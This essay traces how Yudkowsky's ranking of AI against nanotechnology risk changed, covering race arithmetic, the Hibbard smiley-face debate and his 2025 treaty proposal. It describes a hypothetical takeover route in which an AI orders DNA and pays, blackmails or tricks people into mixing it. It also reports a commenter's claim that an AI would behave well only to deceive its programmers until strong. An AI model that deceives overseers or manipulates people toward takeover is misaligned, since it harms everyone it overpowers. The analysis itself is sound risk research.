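In the survival formula p·b + (1 − p)·s, p is the chance that AI comes before nanotechnology, b is the chance of surviving if AI comes first, and s is the chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first. Hurrying to build AI looks good as long as only p changes. With b at 0.5 and s at zero, raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the chance of survival from 20% to 30%.

If hurrying also leads builders to make more mistakes, and b falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of survival falls from 20% to 12%, even though AI is more likely to come first. Hurrying lowers the chance of survival unless b is at least 1/3, since 0.6 × 1/3 is 0.2. If p is already 0.95, hurrying can raise it only to 1, so b must stay above 0.475 for hurrying to improve the chance of survival.

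Yudkowsky's verdict on his 1997 design amounts to setting b to zero. If s is also zero, survival is zero for every value of p. Even if he had still believed everything he had said about nanowar, winning the race with that design would not have saved anyone.

### The problem of careless rivals

Yudkowsky admitted in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he used to argue against slowing down to work on safety, because a project that did so might lose to one that did not. He suspected that people who made this objection found the prospect of losing to a rival much more real and frightening than that of killing everyone by their own mistake. He wrote that he "was not being graded on a curve", because even the best project in the world could build an AI that kills everyone.

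Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pressed him on this in the comments. Legg expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He thought Yudkowsky's group would probably finish too late to matter, because it was small, was attempting a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. Legg wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it, even if that only reduced the chance of it killing us from almost certain to probable.

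Yudkowsky replied that safety can't be added to an AI as a separate part. In his view, friendliness research is AI research with the unstable designs ruled out. He added that people could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time left, and that if they did not have enough time, that was too bad.

Legg thought partial precautions could help a good deal, whereas Yudkowsky thought of friendliness as pass or fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hurried project has a 60% chance of finishing first and a careful one has 10%, and that any rival's AI would kill everyone. If the hurried AI has a 1% chance of being friendly and the careful one has 50%, humanity's chance of survival is 0.6% with haste and 5% with care. If quick precautions raise the hurried AI's chance of being friendly to 20%, haste gives humanity a 12% chance and is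 the better choice.

Yudkowsky was right that finishing first with an AI that kills everyone is no use, but his answer does nothing to stop the rival. A commenter suggested that whoever solved friendliness might combine the solution with someone else's AI. That would work only if the rival waited for the solution or had built an AI that could use it.

### When he put AI ahead of nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays explain how he came to fear AI, but they do not give the date he began to fear it more than nanotechnology. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he counted the risk that nanoweapons would arrive before superintelligence among his good reasons for hurrying. He thought it was a mistake to act on those reasons without knowing how to build a safe AI, but he did not say that the risk had been imaginary.

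One text survives from about the time Yudkowsky changed his mind, because a commenter quoted it under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. On 9 December 2002, he wrote that he would like to see organizations work on raising human intelligence, and would gladly give them his ideas if someone provided at least a hundred million dollars a year. He did not expect that to happen, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computer chips kept getting more powerful. He still thought time was limited, but he now described the limit in terms of computers, whereas in 1999 he had spoken of nanowar. This suggests that his main worry had shifted from nanotechnology to AI, but he did not compare the two dangers in the passage, and the commenter could not tell whether he wrote it before or after his change of mind.

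Yudkowsky therefore changed his ranking sometime between January 2001, when he still considered nanotechnology a much greater risk than AI, and 2006, when he drafted the chapter arguing that AI was the greater danger. Garfinkel also found it unclear when Yudkowsky had dropped his earlier belief.

### Whether the old forecast counts against him

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked because Yudkowsky was saying publicly in 2022 that unaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and many people were taking his word for it. Garfinkel argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He listed six cases in which he thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident, including the nanotechnology forecast, and said he had cherry-picked them.

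Garfinkel gave several reasons for counting that forecast even though Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made it. It closely resembled the later forecast about AI, since in both cases Yudkowsky predicted that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and few others agreed. Yudkowsky had thought about it a great deal and discussed it with people who knew the subject. Garfinkel also noted that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he explained why he had been slow to worry about AI but did not examine his failed forecasts. This is a fair description of the September 2008 essays.

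One commenter compared the exercise to digging up someone's old school essays, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned the views long ago. His website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Others replied that disowning a forecast does not remove it from one's record. One of them thought there was good reason to discount the forecast because it was twenty years old, but not because Yudkowsky had disowned it after it failed.

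Garfinkel asked whether Yudkowsky had ever written about what he learned from the error. Another comment quoted a 2021 dialogue in which Yudkowsky makes fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who had predicted nanowar before 2015. He argues there that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts, so it is unreasonable to hold people of that time to later standards. He adds that a wide range of dates would only have made the same bad reasoning look respectable, and that being plainly wrong helped him notice it.

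The first part of this defence does not fit what he wrote at the time. *The Plan to Singularity* gave a 95% range for nanotechnology, and the whole range was wrong. His concession that the reasoning behind the dates was bad is more convincing.

Another commenter wrote that Yudkowsky was clearly wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive, which is some evidence that he expects technologies too soon. But he may have been right that it would be extremely dangerous for everyone to have it, the commenter added. This distinction matters for judging his later views, because his case against unaligned AI depends much more on what such an AI would do than on when it arrives.

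Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. But he kept the nanotechnology example, writing that it is very unusual for someone that young to decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to deal with it. One of his critics agreed that it was unusual but counted it in Yudkowsky's favour, because most people who hold such beliefs never act on them.

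## The 2008 chapter and the case for ranking AI first

Yudkowsky (2006) set out his new view in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the book, which came out in 2008. Yudkowsky wrote that he could find no major earlier work on the subject to cite. In the chapter he treats nanotechnology mainly as something that a superintelligence would make for itself, whereas in 1999 he had treated it as AI's rival in a race.

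### Picturing AI as a human mind

Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger of AI was that people conclude too early that they understand it. People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains share a design. They share it because complex machinery can evolve only if nearly every member of a species has the parts it depends on. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each gene is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so the adaptation gives almost nobody an advantage. Nothing comparable makes AIs resemble humans, or even each other.

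Knowing this does not stop people from picturing a human. The psychologists Barrett and Keil found in 1996 that people who said God could be in many places at once retold stories as if God were in one place, doing one thing at a time. People made the same mistake, though less often, about an imaginary computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth.

Yudkowsky's other example was the old magazine covers showing a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An alien that likes hard shells has no reason to make itself like soft skin. An artist might miss this, admitting that an insect would prefer insects but arguing that an advanced alien would notice how pleasant soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when he expected a superintelligence to work out what is right and then want to do it.

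He also thought people underestimate what intelligence can do because the word makes them think of Einstein compared with other people, when the more useful comparison is between people and mice. They may then say that intelligence is no match for a gun, forgetting that people needed intelligence to invent guns.

### Technical and philosophical failure

Yudkowsky divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the builders get what they asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. He imagined idealists who program an AI to bring about communism because they expect communism to make people happy. That expectation is a factual belief, which an AI could correct as it learned more. But if they make communism the AI's goal, instead of the happiness they wanted from it, the AI has no reason to reconsider even if it learns that communism doesn't make people happy.

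In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about Army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed their tests but failed at the Pentagon. The researchers had taken all their tank pictures on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognize clouds.

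He applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to take that happiness as their basic reward. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A weak AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligence could fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The programmers would see good behaviour while they could still correct the machine, and the failure would appear only afterwards.

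### Why capability might jump

An AI that improves its own design also gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by adding layers of uranium and graphite at a steady pace. The reaction would die out if k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to, was below one, and grow if k was above one.

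If each self-improvement in an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the chain stops after about 1,667 improvements, or 1/(1 − 0.9994). If the average is 1.0006, the chain never stops. A very small difference in design can therefore change the outcome greatly.

Growth above the threshold can still be slow. With a multiplier of 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,156 rounds to double. That is about twenty minutes if a round takes a second, and more than three years if it takes a day. The multiplier could also fall below one again as the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate this precisely, but he thought a sharp jump was the most likely outcome. In December 2008 he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that self-improvement would probably start well before an AI was much smarter than a human, and that it would bring the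 AI close to the limits of its hardware.

He gave other reasons to expect a jump. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers. An impressive prototype might also attract enough money to buy a thousand times more computing power. He wanted safety plans that would work after a jump and do no harm if progress was slow.

### The route to nanotechnology

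A mind that can think fast still has to act through slow human hands and machines. Yudkowsky argued that it would put all its effort into getting faster ones. He calculated that physics allows a brain a million times faster than ours, which would live through a year in 31 seconds. For such a mind, he described one possible route to molecular nanotechnology:

1. The AI learns enough about how proteins fold to design DNA whose proteins will do particular jobs.
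2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, some of which boasted of delivery within 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks someone into receiving the vials and mixing the contents.
4. The proteins assemble into a primitive machine in liquid that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology or something beyond it.

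Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week from the first step, or some 19,000 years of the AI's own time. He said this was only the scenario he had thought of, and a superintelligence would probably find a better way. The fourth step still sounds exotic, but the first no longer does, since DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting the shapes of most single proteins accurately by 2020.

An AI with this technology could rearrange the solar system without opposition. Yudkowsky wrote that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", a point Bostrom had made in 1999.

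If the first AI to reach this level decides what happens to everyone, its builders have to get it right the first time. Yudkowsky called a strategy "local" if one well-funded group can carry it out, "majoritarian" if most people have to cooperate, and "unanimous" if a single defector can ruin it. He thought unanimous strategies were usually impossible, and persuading every AI developer to stop would be one. Building the first Friendly AI is a local strategy, though an extremely difficult one.

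### Which technology should come first

Yudkowsky called it "something of a trick question" to ask whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. He wrote that the answer has little to do with how dangerous each technology is, and he did not rank the two dangers outright. As in 2001, he asked which technology would help with the other and answered that Friendly AI would help with nanotechnology but not the reverse. Other things being equal, he would "greatly prefer" Friendly AI to come first.

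He still worried a great deal about nanotechnological weapons. But he now described a future in which a well-meaning international consortium prevents accidents and puts up working shields, and everyone dies anyway because someone uses the new nanocomputers to build an AI by brute force. He joked that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point".

The chapter gives good reasons to consider AI the greater danger, though Yudkowsky did not say so. In his account, people might survive nanotechnology, and an unfriendly superintelligence would have nanotechnology as well as its own intelligence. This would make an AI catastrophe worse than a nanotechnology catastrophe, but it does not show that one is more likely than the other.

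It may seem odd to want the greater danger first. In the survival formula, b is the chance of surviving if AI comes first and s is the chance if nanotechnology does. Since survivors of nanotechnology must still face AI, s has two parts:

s = n·c

Here n is the chance of surviving nanotechnology, and c is the chance of then surviving AI. If a Friendly AI can deal with nanotechnology, AI should come first whenever b is greater than n·c.

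Suppose b is 0.3 and n is 0.8, so that AI is much more dangerous than nanotechnology. If people are no better prepared for AI when it comes second, c is also 0.3 and n·c is 0.24, so AI should still come first. If nanocomputers make careless AI easier to build and c falls to 0.2, n·c is only 0.16. But if people use the extra years to learn how to make AI safe and c rises to 0.5, n·c is 0.4 and nanotechnology should come first. With these values of b and n, nanotechnology should come first whenever c is above 0.375.

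The two beliefs are compatible as long as waiting would not leave people much better prepared for AI, and Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to leave them worse prepared. He also wanted the AI to be Friendly, so his preference was no longer an argument for haste.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed sudden ways for intelligent life to end, roughly from most to least probable. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, but like Yudkowsky he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. In an essay the next year, he gave much the same reason as Yudkowsky, that superintelligence might remove the danger from nanotechnology.

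### How others ranked them in 2008

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who wrote the nanotechnology chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, were more worried about war and an unstable arms race than about grey goo. Yudkowsky had held the same view in the late 1990s.

In July 2008, people who studied such dangers met at a conference in Oxford, where Sandberg and Bostrom ran an informal survey. They asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. These were the median answers:

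| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnological accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants thought nanoweapons were more likely than AI to cause a disaster, but equally likely to cause extinction. Taken at face value, the medians suggest that half of the AI disasters that killed a million people would kill everyone, compared with a fifth of the nanoweapon disasters. That fits Yudkowsky's idea that an AI catastrophe would seldom leave survivors. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution, and the people who came to such a conference were not a representative sample of experts. Still, even in this group Yudkowsky's ranking was not the common view.

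### Hibbard's objection

Yudkowsky posted a draft of the chapter online in June 2006, and Hibbard complained at once. He told Yudkowsky that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. He argued that any superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so a molecular smiley face would not fool it. He had also replaced the fixed recognizer in 2004 with one that would keep learning from whether people agreed with it.

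Hibbard (2006) sharpened the criticism in *Reply to AIRisk*. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get more reward, is a general framework, not a single algorithm. He thought Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a person.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI would not be fooled, because nobody would have given it the goal its programmers had in mind. He admitted that for some years he had made a related mistake, judging how stupid an outcome was by how far it was from what he wanted. A week later, he distinguished between telling two things apart and sorting them as a person would. Any program can detect that two pictures differ. But many different rules fit the same set of labelled examples, and if the training examples of "smile" were all human faces, they do not determine whether a molecular smiley counts.

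Two years later, Yudkowsky put numbers on this in *Magical Categories*, pointing out that there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures measuring 256 pixels on each side. A rule that sorts them into smiles and non-smiles must classify every one, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. No collection of examples comes close to singling one out, so the rule an AI learns also depends on how it generalizes.

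Hibbard made his best reply on 15 June 2006, when he told Yudkowsky that people agree very widely about what is human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn their categories. Today's AI models sort pictures much as people do, which suggests he was right about this. But Yudkowsky's objection in *Magical Categories* still holds. An AI that understood smiles perfectly and aimed to produce as many as possible could fix people's faces in permanent smiles. One rewarded for agreement could mass-produce whatever counted as agreement. By the chapter's definitions, this is closer to a philosophical failure than a technical one, because the AI has learned the intended category but the category is a bad goal.

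A commenter on the post also pointed out that the few smiles a young AI could get by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with what it could make later. It would therefore behave well mainly to deceive them until it was strong enough to stop.

Hibbard later acknowledged a fault in his own proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he wrote that the AI would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy, and he credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) described Yudkowsky as a leader in warning about machines whose instructions leave out social norms. He still thought an AI should learn human values statistically, because people cannot write them down as rules.

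### Does the argument need nanotechnology?

In 2013 a materials scientist objected in *For FAI* that talk of nanotechnology made the case for AI risk less credible. Moving single atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and the quantum calculations become far harder as atoms are added. The writer did not see why greater intelligence alone would be enough to overcome these difficulties, and considered AI more probable than nanotechnology. A story that needs both is less probable than one that needs only AI, and Yudkowsky had warned in the chapter that added detail has this effect. The writer was already convinced that a superhuman AI could take over by manipulating people and rigging elections.

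One commenter replied that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen powerful technologies, and that an AI would probably manage at least one of them. Yudkowsky defended the physics and referred readers to Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*. Another commenter, who had tried to make a career in nanotechnology, thought Drexler's physics was right but the engineering would take an AI longer than Yudkowsky expected.

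Someone also objected that the speaker on the beaker would send every machine the same signal. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so even at 20,000 cycles a second, near the upper limit of human hearing, its waves are about 7 centimetres long. Others answered that a small device can detect a long wave, and that the message could include an address for each machine.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a 2023 post by the computational physicist titotal, investigated a later version of the story, in which an AI kills everyone with microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. In the discussion that followed, titotal argued that building the research laboratories alone could take more than a year. But titotal also said in the post that the investigation tested one proposed weapon and did not debunk AI risk as a whole. Another post, *Grey goo is unlikely*, lists obstacles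 to any self-copying machine that would outdo living cells. One is that a machine made of rare materials would soon run short of them, as algae often run short of iron.

Yudkowsky has said that such machines set a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. If so, showing that one weapon would fail is little reassurance, because the AI could choose another. This is a sound reply to the claim that AI would be harmless without nanotechnology. An AI that had to rely on existing factories and power stations, though, would need people to run them for months or years, and people would have longer to notice and respond. The danger could still be very large, but the argument that the first AI would decide the outcome within days would be much weaker.

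### What Yudkowsky asks for now

In 2010 Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2016 Yudkowsky still doubted that governments could do much. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long when computers were everywhere.

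In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international treaty against building superintelligence. They want governments to monitor the advanced chips that AI developers use, and they suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without being monitored. They would also ban the publication of research into more powerful AI methods. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored warnings, they would have other states destroy the data centre, by force if necessary.

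This is close to what the 2008 chapter called a unanimous strategy, which Yudkowsky considered impossible. He wrote in 2006 that the raw materials for AI were already everywhere, even in people's wristwatches, and that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, didn't require large installations. Developers now train the most powerful models in enormous data centres full of specialized chips, which inspectors can find, so the treaty would be easier to enforce than it would have been then. It would become harder to enforce if better methods let people do the same work on ordinary computers, which is why he and Soares want to restrict research as well.

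They also recommend work on making humans more intelligent, so that smarter people might solve the problem. In 2006 Yudkowsky had said he would be pleasantly surprised if such people arrived in time. He compared enhancing human intelligence to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747, which would be harder than building the aircraft. A long halt to AI development could give this slower method enough time to work.

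Nanotechnology remains in his argument as something a superintelligence could build. In the book's main story, an AI first weakens humanity with an engineered virus, and very advanced molecular machines come later. On the book's website, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* cites living things as evidence that powerful machinery can work at the molecular scale, and leaves open whether to call such machinery built by an AI biotechnology or nanotechnology. It treats how long the machinery would take to develop as a separate question.
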